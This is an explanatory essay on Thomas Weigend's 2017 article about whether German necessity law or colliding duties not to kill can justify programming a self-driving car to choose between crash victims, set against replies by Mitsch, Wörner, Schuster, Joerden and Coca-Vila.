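# Thomas Weigend's "Notstandsrecht für selbstfahrende Autos?" on programming self-driving cars to choose between crash victims

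## The article and the German law of necessity it starts from

*Notstandsrecht für selbstfahrende Autos?*, roughly "Necessity law for self-driving cars?", is a seven-page article by the German criminal lawyer Thomas Weigend. It considers a self-driving car that can no longer avoid a fatal crash and can only hit one person or another. Weigend asks whether German necessity law, the rules on harming one interest to save another from danger, can justify a program that decides whom the car hits. The article appeared in October 2017 in the *Zeitschrift für Internationale Strafrechtsdogmatik*, an online journal on the theory of criminal law.

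Weigend works on foreign and international criminal law at the University of Cologne. He and Sabine Gless had already written in 2014 about the criminal law of "intelligent agents", their term for machines that act without a person at the controls. The account of his argument below comes from two later articles that quote and cite it. Mitsch (2018), in *Die Probleme der Kollisionsfälle beim autonomen Fahren*, agrees with him on what a car's sensors can establish. Wörner (2019), in *Der Weichensteller 4.0* ("The switchman 4.0"), rejects his conclusion.

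Long before anyone built a self-driving car, lawyers discussed drivers who can only choose whom to hit. In 1915 Josef Kohler described a driver who cannot stop in time but can still turn left or right, with people standing on every side. Such a driver has a fraction of a second to decide, and a court reviews the decision afterwards, whereas a programmer decides calmly, perhaps years ahead, for people nobody can yet identify. Wörner concedes both differences and points out that the same instruction would prescribe a killing in many future cases. The question was also political in 2017. That June, an ethics commission appointed by the Federal Ministry of Transport had published twenty rules for automated driving.

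This report uses one case throughout, with Weigend's letters for the people involved. Two people, X1 and X2, are in the path of a self-driving car, and it is too late to brake. The car can avoid them only by turning and killing a passer-by, Y. Y is an uninvolved person, meaning someone who is in no danger unless the car turns that way.

### Offence, unlawfulness and blame

German criminal lawyers examine liability in three steps. They ask first whether the conduct matches the definition of an offence, such as intentional killing under § 212 (section 212) of the Criminal Code, then whether it was unlawful, and last whether the person deserves blame for it. A justification, such as self-defence, makes an act that matches the definition lawful. An excuse leaves the act unlawful but frees the person from blame and punishment. A shipwrecked sailor who pushes another off a plank that can carry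 only one of them has at best an excuse.

The distinction between justification and excuse matters a good deal to a car maker, even though neither of these two goes to prison. A person threatened by a lawful act has no right of self-defence against it, so Mitsch recommends testing any proposed justification by asking whether it would be acceptable to take that right from the victim. If the program that steers at Y is lawful, Y has to put up with it. An excuse leaves Y's right intact, but it covers only a person who breaks the law in a tragic situation and under extreme psychological pressure. Wörner argues that a programmer who thinks the situation through in advance is under no such pressure. Even if the programmer were excused, the excuse would not extend to a colleague who helped to write or install the program. A company that wants to sell cars with a rule for such crashes therefore needs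 a justification, or else some reason why the killing does not count as an offence in the first place.

Even the offence definition raises a difficulty that the literature had mostly ignored. Under § 22, an attempt begins when someone takes a direct and immediate step towards the offence. Mitsch asks, without answering, why writing software that may one day kill somebody without justification is not already an attempted killing and, if it is not, at what later point the attempt begins.

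### Justifying necessity

An older English translation of the Criminal Code titles § 34 "Necessity". The official translation on Gesetze im Internet, the federal government's statute website, titles § 34 "Necessity as justification" and § 35 "Necessity as defence". German scholars usually call the two justifying and excusing necessity.

Justifying necessity under § 34 permits a person to harm one interest to avert a present danger to another, whether the endangered interest is their own or someone else's. There must be no other way to avert the danger, the interest saved must substantially outweigh the interest harmed, and the act must be an adequate means. Nearly all German scholars also require the person to know of the danger and act because of it.

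Most of the debate about self-driving cars concerns the weighing of interests. Mitsch complains that it neglects the other conditions of necessity, beginning with the requirement of a present danger. The law has to judge the programmer's conduct, and § 8 of the Code dates an offence to the moment when the offender acted, regardless of when the result occurs. X1 and X2 are in danger once the car bears down on them, but nobody was in danger when the programmer acted. On Mitsch's view, the programmer averts no danger and in fact creates one, at least for the people the car will steer at.

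The objection is strong, but it may exclude too much. It would also rule out § 34 for a program that injures one person slightly to save another's life, though a human driver could often justify the same manoeuvre. Programmers can rely on § 34 only if the danger it requires is understood as the one that exists when the program runs.

§ 34 also requires that no other means of averting the danger be available, yet keeping self-driving cars off the road would avert every danger they bring. Hardly anyone wants that, and Mitsch accepts that there are sound legal reasons against it, but he insists that whoever relies on § 34 must state them. He also gives an example in which the better alternative is visible on the spot. A car must pass an obstacle on the left, where it would run over a young woman, or on the right, where it would run over her four-year-old child. The mother signals desperately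 that the driver should hit her. A human driver could see this and respond, but Mitsch expects the self-driving car to miss the signal. He thinks that her consent, combined with necessity, could justify even her death, and that it rules out hitting the child.

The textbook example for adequacy is taking a blood sample by force to save a life. Many lawyers hold that nobody should have to submit to this, even if the gain is far greater than the harm. Mitsch distinguishes the imagined scenes a programmer knows from the real danger a driver perceives and reacts to.

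The weighing is different in defensive necessity, where the harm falls on the person from whom the danger comes. The law permits more harm to that person than to a bystander. Armin Engländer, whom Mitsch quotes, holds that a manufacturer may not program a car to save its user by killing another road user, unless that person caused the danger. Y did not cause the danger, so defensive necessity cannot justify steering at Y. It could at most apply to harming X1 and X2, if they were responsible for the emergency.

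Weigend doubts that a program can handle even this much. In the passage that Mitsch quotes with approval, Weigend imagines that X is in the car's path because X is drunk through X's own fault, has sudden heart failure, or is a police officer on duty. He writes that the sensors will hardly be able to tell which, and that the answer depends partly on normative judgment. He concludes that the special conditions of defensive necessity have no place in the car's program. Better sensors would answer only the factual part of this objection, because somebody would still have to decide how far a drunk pedestrian is responsible for standing in the road.

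### The two excuses

Excusing necessity under § 35 covers people who break the law to save themselves, a relative or another person close to them from danger to life, limb or liberty. It applies even when saving one life means taking another, as in the plank case. It does not apply to people who could reasonably be expected to accept the danger, in particular because they caused it.

The programmer is not in the car and is not close to X1 or X2, which is ordinarily enough to exclude § 35. Mitsch cites Weigend among those who emphasize this point, and notes that the lack of a present danger is a further obstacle, which the discussion of § 35 has not fully examined.

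German scholars have developed an unwritten, "supra-statutory" excuse for people who kill to save strangers in a tragic emergency, a case § 35 does not cover. Its scope is uncertain. Courts discussed the idea after 1945 in trials of doctors who had handed over some psychiatric patients to the Nazi killing programme and said they had done so to save the rest. A few courts spared such defendants punishment before 1950, but the Federal Court of Justice has never followed them. Wörner treats the excuse as established but admits that it undercuts the choice made in § 35 to excuse only those who save themselves or people close to them. She also applies § 35's limit for people who caused the danger themselves. Engländer gives the example of a driver who cannot claim the excuse because he was going much too fast to stop when he killed one person to spare others.

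### The switchman case

The standard example comes from Hans Welzel, who in 1951 turned an idea of Karl Engisch's into a specific case. A goods wagon breaks loose and races down a valley towards a passenger train. If it stays on its track, it will kill many people. A railwayman sees this and at the last minute switches the points, sending the wagon into the only siding, where some men are unloading another wagon. Three of them die, as he foresaw.

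Wörner takes the case through the three steps. The railwayman has killed three people within the meaning of § 212. He cannot claim self-defence, because the workers were not attacking anyone. The passengers were in present danger, and he could avert it only by using the siding, so the case meets the opening conditions of § 34. But § 34 does not justify the act, because on the prevailing view the passengers' lives do not substantially outweigh the workers' lives. Section 35 does not excuse him either, because the passengers are strangers to him. Throwing the points is therefore unlawful, but the railwayman may still escape punishment through the supra-statutory excuse.

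If the railwayman leaves the points alone, he acts lawfully, however many passengers die. Under § 13 of the *German Criminal Code*, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation, a person is liable for an omission only if he is "legally responsible for ensuring that the result does not occur" and the omission is equivalent to a positive act. A railwayman may well have such a responsibility towards the passengers. Wörner replies that even then the law cannot reasonably require him to save them by sacrificing the workers. His duty not to kill the workers prevails over any duty to rescue the passengers.

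A variant by Jan Joerden shows that this result does not depend on the numbers. Here the runaway wagon carries five people and is heading for a munitions train, while five workers are on the siding. Although five lives are at stake on each side, the railwayman has to leave the points as they are, because § 34 requires the interest saved to substantially outweigh the one sacrificed.

If the wagon case is applied to the road, a car that brakes in its lane and hits X1 and X2 resembles the wagon on its original track, and a car that swerves into Y resembles the wagon in the siding. The programmer would then have to let the car continue in its lane. Wörner accepts the comparison and lists Weigend among those who reject it.

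### Why lives may not be weighed

The prevailing view rules out comparing lives by quality, such as railway workers against travellers, or by quantity, such as three against fifty. Wörner traces this to Article 1 of the Basic Law, the German constitution, under which human dignity is inviolable. She repeats the familiar argument that if saving more people could justify killing fewer, doctors in an emergency could take the heart, lungs, kidneys and liver of one healthy person for five patients who need them. A few German authors, some with regret, have begun to reconsider the rule for very unequal numbers, such as one against a hundred, but it remains the starting point.

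Its main judicial support is the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. Parliament had passed an Aviation Security Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and an incident in January 2003 in which an armed man circled over Frankfurt's banking district in a hijacked light aircraft. § 14(3) of the Act allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that someone was about to use to kill people, if nothing else would avert the danger. Six people who said they often flew challenged the provision, and the Court declared it void.

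The Court reasoned partly that the constitution did not let the federation use military weapons in response to a disaster of this kind. The part of its reasoning that matters for necessity law combined the right to life with human dignity. The Court held that every human life has equal value and that the state may not treat a person as a mere object. Passengers and crew on a hijacked plane cannot influence what happens to them. If the state shoots the plane down, it uses their deaths as a means of saving others and decides unilaterally whether they live.

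The Court then considered the arguments for allowing it. It called the idea that passengers consent when they board "an entirely preposterous fiction". It rejected the argument that they were going to die anyway, because life and dignity have the same protection however short the time a person has left, and because people on the ground usually could not be sure of the outcome. Pilots and cabin crew had told the Court how unreliable such information would be. The Court also refused to regard the passengers as part of the weapon. It left undecided whether citizens might ever have a duty to give their lives for a state threatened with collapse, since the Act dealt with lesser emergencies. The state must protect the people on the ground, but only by constitutional means.

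The dignity objection did not apply to planes with only attackers on board. The Court reasoned that attackers started the events and could stop them, so the state holds them responsible for their own conduct when it shoots at them. Defensive necessity rests on a similar idea.

The judges expressly declined to decide how criminal law should treat someone who gives or carries out the order anyway, so an excuse for the minister or the pilot remains possible. Justification is harder to defend after 2006, even though the case concerned the powers of the state and a programmer at a car company is a private person. Section 34 is itself a statute, and reading it to permit the deliberate killing of innocent people would give such killings the lawful status that the Court said parliament could not confer. Most German criminal lawyers therefore interpret § 34 in line with the judgment. Wörner applies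 the judgment directly to software, arguing that a programmer cannot have in advance a permission that parliament could not grant for hijacked aircraft.

### The trolley problem

English-speaking readers will know a similar case as the trolley problem. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from a track with five men on it to a track with one. Judith Jarvis Thomson later named the problem, replaced the driver with a bystander at the switch, and compared this with the case of a man who could stop the trolley by pushing a fat man off a bridge. Foot and Thomson both assumed that it is permissible to turn the trolley towards the one person, and wanted to explain why it is not permissible to kill one person to save five in other cases that look much the same. Welzel was asking whether a railwayman deserves blame for throwing the points, which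 German law does not permit him to do.

The cases also differ in who does the killing. Foot's driver kills someone on either track, and she described him as facing two duties not to kill. Welzel's railwayman kills only if he intervenes. In the passage Wörner quotes, Weigend says the programmer may not program the car either to kill X1 and X2 or to run over Y, which puts the programmer closer to Foot's driver than to Welzel's railwayman.

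## Weigend's argument that conflicting duties can justify the programmer

Weigend treats the programmer as subject to two prohibitions but able to obey only one. On this view, the programmer acts lawfully by obeying either. Weigend turns to conflicting duties on page 603, after rejecting defensive necessity on page 602 and before dealing with excuses on page 604.

### Why necessity and excuses do not help

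Wörner mentions Weigend's proposal as one of several recent attempts to solve the problem, most of which, she thinks, are meant to preserve the ban on weighing lives. Because of that ban, § 34 cannot justify killing Y, so Weigend needs a justification that applies when the interests on both sides are equal.

Defensive necessity might have decided between the equal duties, but Weigend rules it out on page 602 because the car's sensors cannot detect why X is in the road. Volker Erb, whom Mitsch also quotes, went further in 2017. He wrote that no technology, however refined its sensors and however great its computing power, could judge how far each person deserved protection. A computer that could do so could in principle replace judges and prosecutors, which Erb thought completely utopian. His prediction looks much less certain today, but Weigend's examples do not depend on it, because a pedestrian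 who has collapsed drunk and one whose heart has just stopped may look the same to any observer, human or machine.

Mitsch adds an example from the law of self-defence. A man on the left of the road is pointing a loaded pistol at someone on the right, and the car must hit one of them. § 32 permits running the man over in defence of his victim if he is a robber or a murderer, but not if he is a police officer making a lawful arrest. Even a car that could tell the difference would have to determine other facts, such as whether the victim had deliberately provoked the attack or whether the attacker was mentally ill. Mitsch concludes that a program can reproduce the standard of § 34 only incompletely and may choose wrongly. He does expect a car to register some facts, including the number of people on each side, which German law forbids it to weigh.

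Mitsch objects that there is no present danger, that the car need not be released, and that the programmer perceives no actual emergency. The last point matters because a driver who sees the danger can adjust his reaction to it and so stay within the limits of § 34. Some lawyers also require people to examine the situation conscientiously before relying on a justification, which Mitsch thinks a programmer is even less able to do.

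On page 604, Weigend rejects an excuse under § 35 because the programmer is a stranger to the people in danger. Even if the programmer had an excuse, as Joerden argues in Eric Hilgendorf's collection *Autonome Systeme und neue Mobilität* (2017), it would not release him from the duty to choose a lawful program when one is available.

### Two duties not to kill

German law resolves conflicts of duties according to whether each duty requires a person to act or to refrain. A lifeguard who can reach only one of two drowning swimmers has two duties to act and may save either. If a duty to act conflicts with a duty to refrain, the person must normally refrain. Joerden gives the exception of a father who can save his child from starving only by taking a loaf from a baker. § 34 permits the theft because the child's life far outweighs the bread, but no such exception applies to the switchman.

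Weigend distinguishes the programmer's position from the switchman's. As Wörner quotes him, the programmer faces a "collision of two (hypothetical, because still in the distant future) duties to refrain". The general ban on killing forbids programming the car to kill X1 and X2 just as it forbids programming it to kill Y. If that is right, Y has no priority, because the same duty protects all three people.

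By using the word "hypothetical", Weigend concedes Mitsch's point about timing, but this weakens his argument less here than under § 34, because a duty not to kill can bind someone long before anybody dies. Joerden, who rejects the idea that duties to refrain collide, gives the good example of a bomber who cannot plead that he did not know who would be passing when his time bomb went off. If the programmer already has a duty not to kill whoever turns out to be Y, he also has a duty not to kill whoever turn out to be X1 and X2.

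Weigend's comparison depends on the claim that a programmer who keeps the car in its lane kills X1 and X2, whereas the switchman who leaves the points alone only lets the passengers die. Frank Peter Schuster defends this claim in detail in Hilgendorf's collection, replying to Joerden from the car makers' point of view and as a declared supporter of the technology. Schuster says the usual solution to the switchman case rests on three principles: all lives have equal rank, a secure position deserves more protection than a prospect of rescue, and killing by an act weighs more heavily than letting someone die. He accepts the first but argues that the other two do not resolve the programmer's case.

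The workers on the siding have a secure position because they are already standing on the safe track. When the programmer writes the code, nobody has such a position yet. The same person may be the lone passer-by one day and part of the group that the car avoids on another. Schuster points out that the programmer acts whichever rule he writes, since "brake without steering" is also an instruction. A programmer who goes on working therefore cannot leave the outcome to fate. On a bend, even "going straight ahead" is ambiguous, because the car could follow the curve of the lane or let its momentum carry it into a field.

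The bend shows that staying on course can require as much steering as leaving it, but it does not settle how the law should classify the result. Joerden thinks that letting the car drive on is killing by omission, by failing to swerve, and Wörner likewise insists that saving the people ahead requires an act. Lawyers often classify conduct by how it changes the victim's situation, not by whether somebody typed a command. Schuster's argument about secure positions has a similar limit. It holds for everyone at the time of programming, but Y will be standing safely on the pavement when the program runs.

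### Hruschka and Neumann on colliding duties to refrain

Many lawyers doubt that two duties to refrain can collide. They cite the philosopher Christian Wolff, who wrote in 1744 that prohibitory laws never conflict. The reasoning is that a person can obey any number of prohibitions at once by doing nothing. The natural lawyers called duties to refrain "perfect" and duties to act "imperfect", since a duty to act may have to give way.

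Joachim Hruschka, on whom Weigend partly relies, argued in the 1980s that such collisions of duties are possible. He discussed one case set in the Elbe tunnel and another in which a driver is going the wrong way on a motorway. In Joerden's account of the motorway case, the driver must not drive on, stop, turn round, reverse or leave the motorway except at an exit, so he breaks a rule whatever he does. The argument works only if the prohibitions together cover everything he could do.

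Joerden replies that one of the five prohibitions is actually a duty to act. The driver can obey the other four by doing nothing, but to stop driving on he has to take his foot off the accelerator and press the brake. On this analysis, a duty to act conflicts with several duties to refrain, and Wolff was right.

This reply is less convincing when doing nothing is physically impossible. Schuster recalls the crowd disaster at the 2010 Loveparade, a music festival in Duisburg. A person pushed forward by the crowd cannot stand still and may have to step on one of two people who have fallen in front of him. Schuster thinks it would be wrong to call either step an unlawful attack. He also imagines a junction where, after a change in the traffic signs, four one-way streets all lead inwards. A driver who is already there must be allowed to leave by one of them.

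Schuster admits that the programmer differs from the person in the crowd, because the programmer could refuse to work on crash algorithms. He replies that refusing would achieve nothing, since about three thousand people would still die on German roads each year and other countries would develop the technology. That is a sound reason for wanting self-driving cars, but it does not show that the programmer could not avoid the conflict. Schuster neither adopts nor rejects the conflict of duties as a defence.

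Ulfrid Neumann's theory, published in 2001, is more useful to Weigend because it applies even if the programmer is not trapped. According to Wörner, Neumann assesses duties by their aims, so the aim of not killing X1 and X2 and the aim of not killing Y are both interests in rescue, with equal rank. The programmer acts lawfully whichever he serves. It no longer matters whether he serves it by an act or an omission, so Joerden's analysis of the motorway case no longer holds, and Wörner attacks the theory for this reason.

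Under § 34, the rule that lives may not be weighed against each other prevents the programmer from relying on necessity. The same rule supports a defence based on conflicting duties, which requires only that the duties be equal in rank. Because lives may not be weighed, the duties are equal whether two people are in the car's path or twenty.

### What kind of defence it is

German scholars disagree about why a person who cannot fulfil both of two equal duties goes unpunished. Most regard the conflict as an unwritten justification. Schuster explains it by the maxim that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, and he would consider saying that the conduct does not even meet the definition of an offence. Others accept only an excuse, and Schuster lists the textbook Weigend wrote with Hans-Heinrich Jescheck among them.

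A mere excuse would be of little use to a programmer, and Wörner presents the 2017 article's argument as one about lawful conduct. Neither she nor Schuster explains how that argument fits with the textbook. The difference between justification and excuse matters to Y, who normally has to tolerate whatever a justification permits. Schuster leaves open whether the victims of colliding prohibitions should have this duty to tolerate, and gives that uncertainty as a reason for preferring to say that there is no offence.

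An example from Mitsch makes the loss to Y look smaller. A self-driving car is heading for an unconscious man on the road and could avoid him only by killing pedestrians on either side. A lorry driver sees this, accelerates and rams the car, saving the man but killing the car's passengers. The lorry driver can escape conviction only if he was defending the man against an unlawful attack. But an attack requires human conduct, and the passengers, who may have been reading or asleep, did nothing unlawful. Mitsch concludes that people whom a self-driving car endangers have no right of self-defence against it at any point in the journey. If he is right, Y hardly had a right of self-defence for the programmer's justification to take away. Y could still damage the car to stop it under § 228 of the Civil Code, a separate rule cited by Joerden that permits people to defend themselves against dangerous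 objects.

### The random generator

If either program is lawful, the programmer does not have to decide in advance who will die. According to Wörner, Weigend (p. 603) would allow the programmer to use a random generator for these very rare cases, since the car cannot save everyone. She does not say that he requires it. Wörner also cites Neumann and Till Zimmermann, whose 2009 book deals with killing people to save others, on using lots or similar methods when duties to refrain collide.

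She lists Schuster as agreeing for self-driving cars, but his chapter gives little support for that. Schuster mentions the random generator as other people's proposal and says its decisions would resemble a human driver's unpredictable reactions and be no better. He expects that programmers would drop the idea and try to spare as many people as possible. He also notes that a computer cannot produce truly random numbers without external input, such as a physical process. This difficulty is minor, because fairness requires only that nobody can predict or influence the result.

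The following illustration applies three possible rules to X1, X2 and Y. It assumes that anyone the car hits dies and that the car has no other option.

| Rule in the program | Chance of death for X1 and for X2 | Chance of death for Y | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay on course | 1 each | 0 | 2 |
| Always swerve | 0 each | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin | ½ each | ½ | 1.5 |

The last figure is the average of the first two, ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5. The coin gives each person the same chance of surviving, but it leads on average to half a death more than always swerving. The difference grows with the size of the group. With a hundred people in the car's path and one beside it, the coin would lead to 50.5 expected deaths, and always swerving to one.

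A lottery can also take into account how many people are on each side. Suppose each of the three people had one ticket and the car spared the winner's side. X1 and X2 would each have a one-third probability of dying and Y a two-thirds probability, which makes 4/3 expected deaths. This lottery gives every person equal weight in the draw but no longer an equal chance of survival. The idea of equal rank does not by itself determine which of these two kinds of equality is fair.

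Joerden objects to any lottery here. He accepts chance as a way to decide which of two equally suitable patients gets the only available heart, because giving it to either is lawful. In his view only staying on course is lawful for the car, and a program that chose at random whether to stay on course would be like one that chose at random whether to drive through town at 50 or 100 kilometres an hour. The comparison is apt if he is right that only staying on course is lawful, but it cannot prove this against Weigend, who holds that both courses are lawful.

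### Numbers and passengers

Neither Wörner nor Mitsch reports whether Weigend permits, requires or rejects choosing by the number of victims, or whether he thinks a car may put its own passengers first. The points below are consequences of his argument, and he may or may not have accepted them.

An obligation to save the larger group would be hard to derive from a conflict of equal duties, because it would imply that two lives rank above one, and the duties would then no longer be equal. But if the programmer may fulfil either duty, he may apparently write a rule that always swerves towards the smaller group or one that always hits the larger. The lifeguard has a similar freedom, but he uses it once and under pressure, whereas a programmer fixes the outcome for every car that runs the software. A random generator would avoid any fixed preference, but making it compulsory would require a separate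 principle that everyone must have an equal chance.

The distribution of donor organs shows that the law can restrict the choice when the same conflict recurs. In 2015, according to Schuster, 1,233 people were on the waiting list for a liver and 730 livers were available. The Transplantation Act prescribes medical criteria, above all urgency and the prospect of success, together with equality of opportunity, rather than leaving the decision to the doctor on duty. A patient's social worth does not count. Parliament could likewise accept that the programmer's duties conflict and still prescribe how he must resolve the conflict, within constitutional limits.

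The argument also seems to extend to passengers. Suppose the car will kill its only occupant unless it swerves into Y. The ban on killing forbids both a program that kills the occupant and one that kills Y, so on Weigend's reasoning a rule that always protects the occupant would be as lawful as a coin toss. Schuster expects manufacturers to want such a rule, because he thinks nobody would buy a car that sacrificed its occupants to spare others. He would also count it against people if they had caused the danger, for instance by running across the road drunk for fun. A program that did so would have to recognize why they were there, and Weigend doubted that a car's sensors could do this (p. 602).

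## The objection that a car may not be steered at an uninvolved person

Wörner tests Weigend's argument on a case of her own. Five teenagers suddenly run into the road in front of a self-driving car. Oncoming traffic blocks the way to the left, and braking will not save them. The car could turn right, but it would kill a mother and her child. Wörner concludes that the car must not swerve. It must therefore be programmed to drive into the five teenagers, a result she admits is hardly satisfying. In her view, nobody else may save the five at the expense of the mother and child either, including a human driver and the teenagers themselves.

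Jan Joerden's chapter in Hilgendorf's collection has a similar case. A car carrying five people rolls out of a garage exit into the path of a self-driving car, which can miss it only by mounting the footpath, where a child is playing. Joerden leaves open whom a court would punish. The main offender might be the buyer who uses the car, with the programmer at most an accomplice. But he holds that only a program that drives straight on is lawful. If a human driver turned towards the child, he argues, a marksman could lawfully shoot the driver, because even an excused attack is unlawful. The five people also could not lawfully save themselves by turning the self-driving car towards the child, even if they had the means. It is hard to see how a program could lawfully do for them what they may not do themselves.

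Armin Engländer also applies the switchman rule to the car, but he thinks the programmer could be excused, which Joerden and Wörner reject. He also relies on permitted risk, a risk the law accepts because the activity is generally beneficial, to explain why a programmer is not liable for harm to the people ahead. Wörner thinks this argument is unnecessary because staying on course is already the lawful alternative.

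The ban on weighing lives produces this result only together with a second premise, that killing by an act is worse than letting die. Joerden puts the ban in terms of infinity. If one life is worth infinitely much, five lives are worth five times infinity, which is still infinity, so the ban only makes the two sides equal. The second premise breaks the tie, though Joerden says lawyers often leave it unspoken. He traces it to a Kantian ethics of duty, and thinks most Anglo-American criminal lawyers would let the switchman choose if five lives were at stake on each track. Weigend can accept the ban, so his dispute with Wörner and Joerden concerns how the second premise applies to software.

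Welzel drew a different lesson from the switchman case. Joerden quotes him as writing that a railwayman who leaves the points alone acts wrongly in law and in ethics. In Welzel's view, the man must switch them, although he incurs guilt by sacrificing the few. Joerden objects that only someone who counts lives can say this. The objection is fair, but the rule now named after the switchman comes from later scholars, not from Welzel.

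### Wörner's reply to Weigend

Wörner accepts both of the duties not to kill that Weigend relies on, but denies that they conflict. In Wörner's view, they run in parallel, and the programmer can obey both at once by "not programming" (*Nichtprogrammieren*).

But the programmer cannot save the people in the road by not programming. The car needs positive commands, and she lists full braking, swerving and avoiding a collision. The duty to save them is therefore a duty to act. In her example, the only command that would help is to swerve right, which she equates with "kill mother and child". The programmer, like the switchman, would then be unable to save anyone without breaching a duty to refrain.

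Ulfrid Neumann's theory avoids this result by treating both duties as interests in rescue. Wörner objects that it brings consequences back into a system built on duties, because it assesses conduct by its aim rather than its kind. She also argues that if only the aim of rescue counts, the switchman in the original case may save five people on a runaway wagon by sending it into five workers. Anyone who wants that result, she says, should argue openly about the foundations of the law instead of adjusting its doctrines.

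The first charge is only partly right. Under a theory that ranked outcomes, the programmer would have to save the larger group, whereas when duties are equal he may save the smaller one. But Neumann's theory, like consequentialism, treats the difference between act and omission as unimportant.

The second charge is more damaging. Weigend could answer that the switchman has only one duty to refrain, towards the workers, while the programmer has two. But he can say this only if the programmer really kills someone whichever path he chooses, and then he can no longer rely on Neumann's theory. If he keeps the theory, he has to absolve the switchman too.

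### Whether a programmer can do nothing

Taken literally, "not programming" means nobody writes software for self-driving cars. Günther Sander and Jörg Hollering come close to that conclusion. Wörner reports that they oppose the use of such cars because they doubt the cars could ever resolve these cases satisfactorily. She does not go so far, because she thinks the gain in safety is too great to give up.

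She must therefore mean only that the programmer writes the rest of the software and leaves out the swerve. The car then drives into the five teenagers. He has obeyed the duty not to kill them only if he has let them die rather than killed them. Her claim that he can obey all the duties at once assumes that he only lets them die, so it cannot be used to prove that he does.

The railway case makes that assumption look easier to defend than it is. The switchman has no part in the wagon's approach, whereas a car maker programs the car's speed, steering and braking, and these instructions bring it to the teenagers. Wörner's lawful program must also include full braking, one of her examples of a positive command, because nobody thinks the car should hit the five at full speed. If the software scores every possible path, including the one straight ahead, and follows the best one, a programmer who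 wants the car to stay in its lane has to make the lane score better than the pavement.

In *Self-driving Cars in Dilemmatic Situations*, Coca-Vila (2017) describes a case in which a pedestrian carelessly steps in front of a car. If the car brakes, a motorcyclist following too closely will crash into its rear window and die; if it does not, the pedestrian will die. Braking takes a command and driving on does not, so a lawyer who looked only at commands would have to forbid the car to brake. That answer is strange, since most people would first want to know why the pedestrian was in the road and why the motorcyclist was so close.

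These difficulties weaken Wörner's argument more than her conclusion. Even if both paths require a command, the teenagers are in danger once they run in front of the car, while the mother and child are safe unless it turns. A better defence of the switchman rule would start from this difference rather than from the number of commands.

### Schuster on old and new dilemmas

Frank Peter Schuster thinks that the difference disappears at the time of programming. In *Das Dilemma-Problem aus Sicht der Automobilhersteller* (2016), presented at a conference in Munich, he tentatively suggested conflicting duties to refrain as a solution. He also listed rules that a programmer might adopt if this solution worked. The car would certainly have to damage property rather than injure people. He considered favouring children, because the Civil Code does not hold young children liable for road accidents,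 but excluded any other preference by age or supposed social value.

By 2023 Schuster had dropped the question mark and wrote that the programmer does face two conflicting duties to refrain. He counted Weigend among those who reach a similar result, and cited Weigend for two of the supporting claims: that a car has no natural route it would follow if left alone (p. 602), and that programming is an act whichever path the programmer chooses (p. 603).

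Schuster compares the old dilemmas with two new ones, the self-driving car and the shortage of ventilators in the pandemic. In his first hospital case, five patients arrive together and only two ventilators are free. The doctor has a duty to act for each patient but can fulfil only two of these duties, and may choose which. In the second case, every ventilator is in use, one of them by an 83-year-old man, when a 35-year-old father with much better chances arrives. Schuster holds that the doctor must leave the older man connected.

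In Schuster's view, the 83-year-old is protected because he already has his place, like a shipwrecked passenger who has found a seat in a lifeboat. Schuster does not base this on the difference between act and omission. Switching off a ventilator looks like an act, but if an engineer built one that stops unless it receives a new signal every hour, the doctor would only have to withhold the signal. Schuster thinks criminal liability cannot depend on such a detail.

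Schuster likens the programmer to the doctor in the first case, because no potential victim has a secure place yet. The ventilator example is a persuasive argument against Wörner, because the line between act and omission is at least as arbitrary in software as in a machine that needs an hourly signal.

It also exposes a weakness in Schuster's argument. Suppose a hospital installed software, written before it admitted any patients, that moved ventilators to patients with better chances of survival. No patient was on a ventilator when the programmer wrote the software, but the 83-year-old would be on one when it disconnected him. If early programming does not remove his protection, it is hard to see why it should remove Y's. Schuster also argues that the right program lowers everyone's risk in advance, but that argument concerns permitted risk and does not depend on a conflict of duties.

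### What each person can demand

Coca-Vila asks what legal position each person has and whether anyone has to accept a danger that would otherwise fall on someone else. He thinks the solution does not depend on whether a duty requires someone to act or to refrain, and he sets aside the old question of whether prohibitions can collide.

Weigend starts from the principle of autonomy, under which each person is responsible for the dangers they create and has to bear their own misfortunes, however undeserved. A person in danger may shift the harm onto whoever is responsible for the danger, through self-defence or defensive necessity. He explains § 34 as a narrow exception based on solidarity. People sometimes have to accept minor harm to save a stranger from something much worse, but solidarity does not oblige anyone to give up their life.

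He applies this to a car whose brakes fail. It can save its only occupant by driving onto the pavement, where it will kill a pedestrian. Neither of them did anything wrong, but the pedestrian has no part in the traffic or in the emergency. Coca-Vila concludes that nobody may ever program a car to do this. Wörner agrees, and adds that people who choose a self-driving car accept this limit. Weigend's reasoning, by contrast, seems to allow a rule that always protects the occupant.

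In another of Coca-Vila's cases, roughly ten young adults recklessly run across a road in front of a car travelling at the correct speed. The car can avoid them only by hitting an elderly cyclist on the hard shoulder. Because the ten are partly responsible for the danger and the cyclist is not, they could demand that the car turn towards him only if their interest substantially outweighed his. Coca-Vila refuses to add their lives together, just as he would not let a thousand people's jellyfish stings outweigh one person's drowning. He therefore compares one life with one life, and concludes that the ten cannot make the demand.

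The numbers in this case are more extreme than in Wörner's, but the reason for the result is better because it does not depend on what the programmer typed. It also gives weight to fault, so it is open to Weigend's doubt that sensors could detect why people are in the road. Coca-Vila deliberately leaves that technical problem aside.

Coca-Vila's account can also deal with a bend in the road, which is a problem for anyone who equates staying on course with doing nothing. He treats a manoeuvre as legally neutral if people generally expect it, even if it takes some action. On this view, a car that steers around a bend merely continues on its expected course, while one that changes lanes to hit someone else redirects the harm. He admits that the line is not always easy to draw.

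Expectations are an uncertain basis for Y's protection, because they depend partly on how manufacturers program their cars. If every car swerved towards the smaller group, people would eventually come to expect it. The best reply is that Y's protection comes from the traffic rules, which reserve the pavement for pedestrians whatever cars usually do in an emergency.

### Kohler's driver

In Josef Kohler's 1915 case, the driver can only choose whom to hit, and no potential victim is uninvolved. In the version Wörner discusses, every path kills particular members of the same group. Kohler opposed punishing the driver.

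Everyone in the group is in danger from the start, so nobody is in the position of the mother and child. Wörner accepts that the programmer then owes all of them a duty to act, by making the car swerve if that can avoid killing them. The swerve becomes unlawful only insofar as it sacrifices a third party. To that extent, she and Weigend agree that the car may leave its course.

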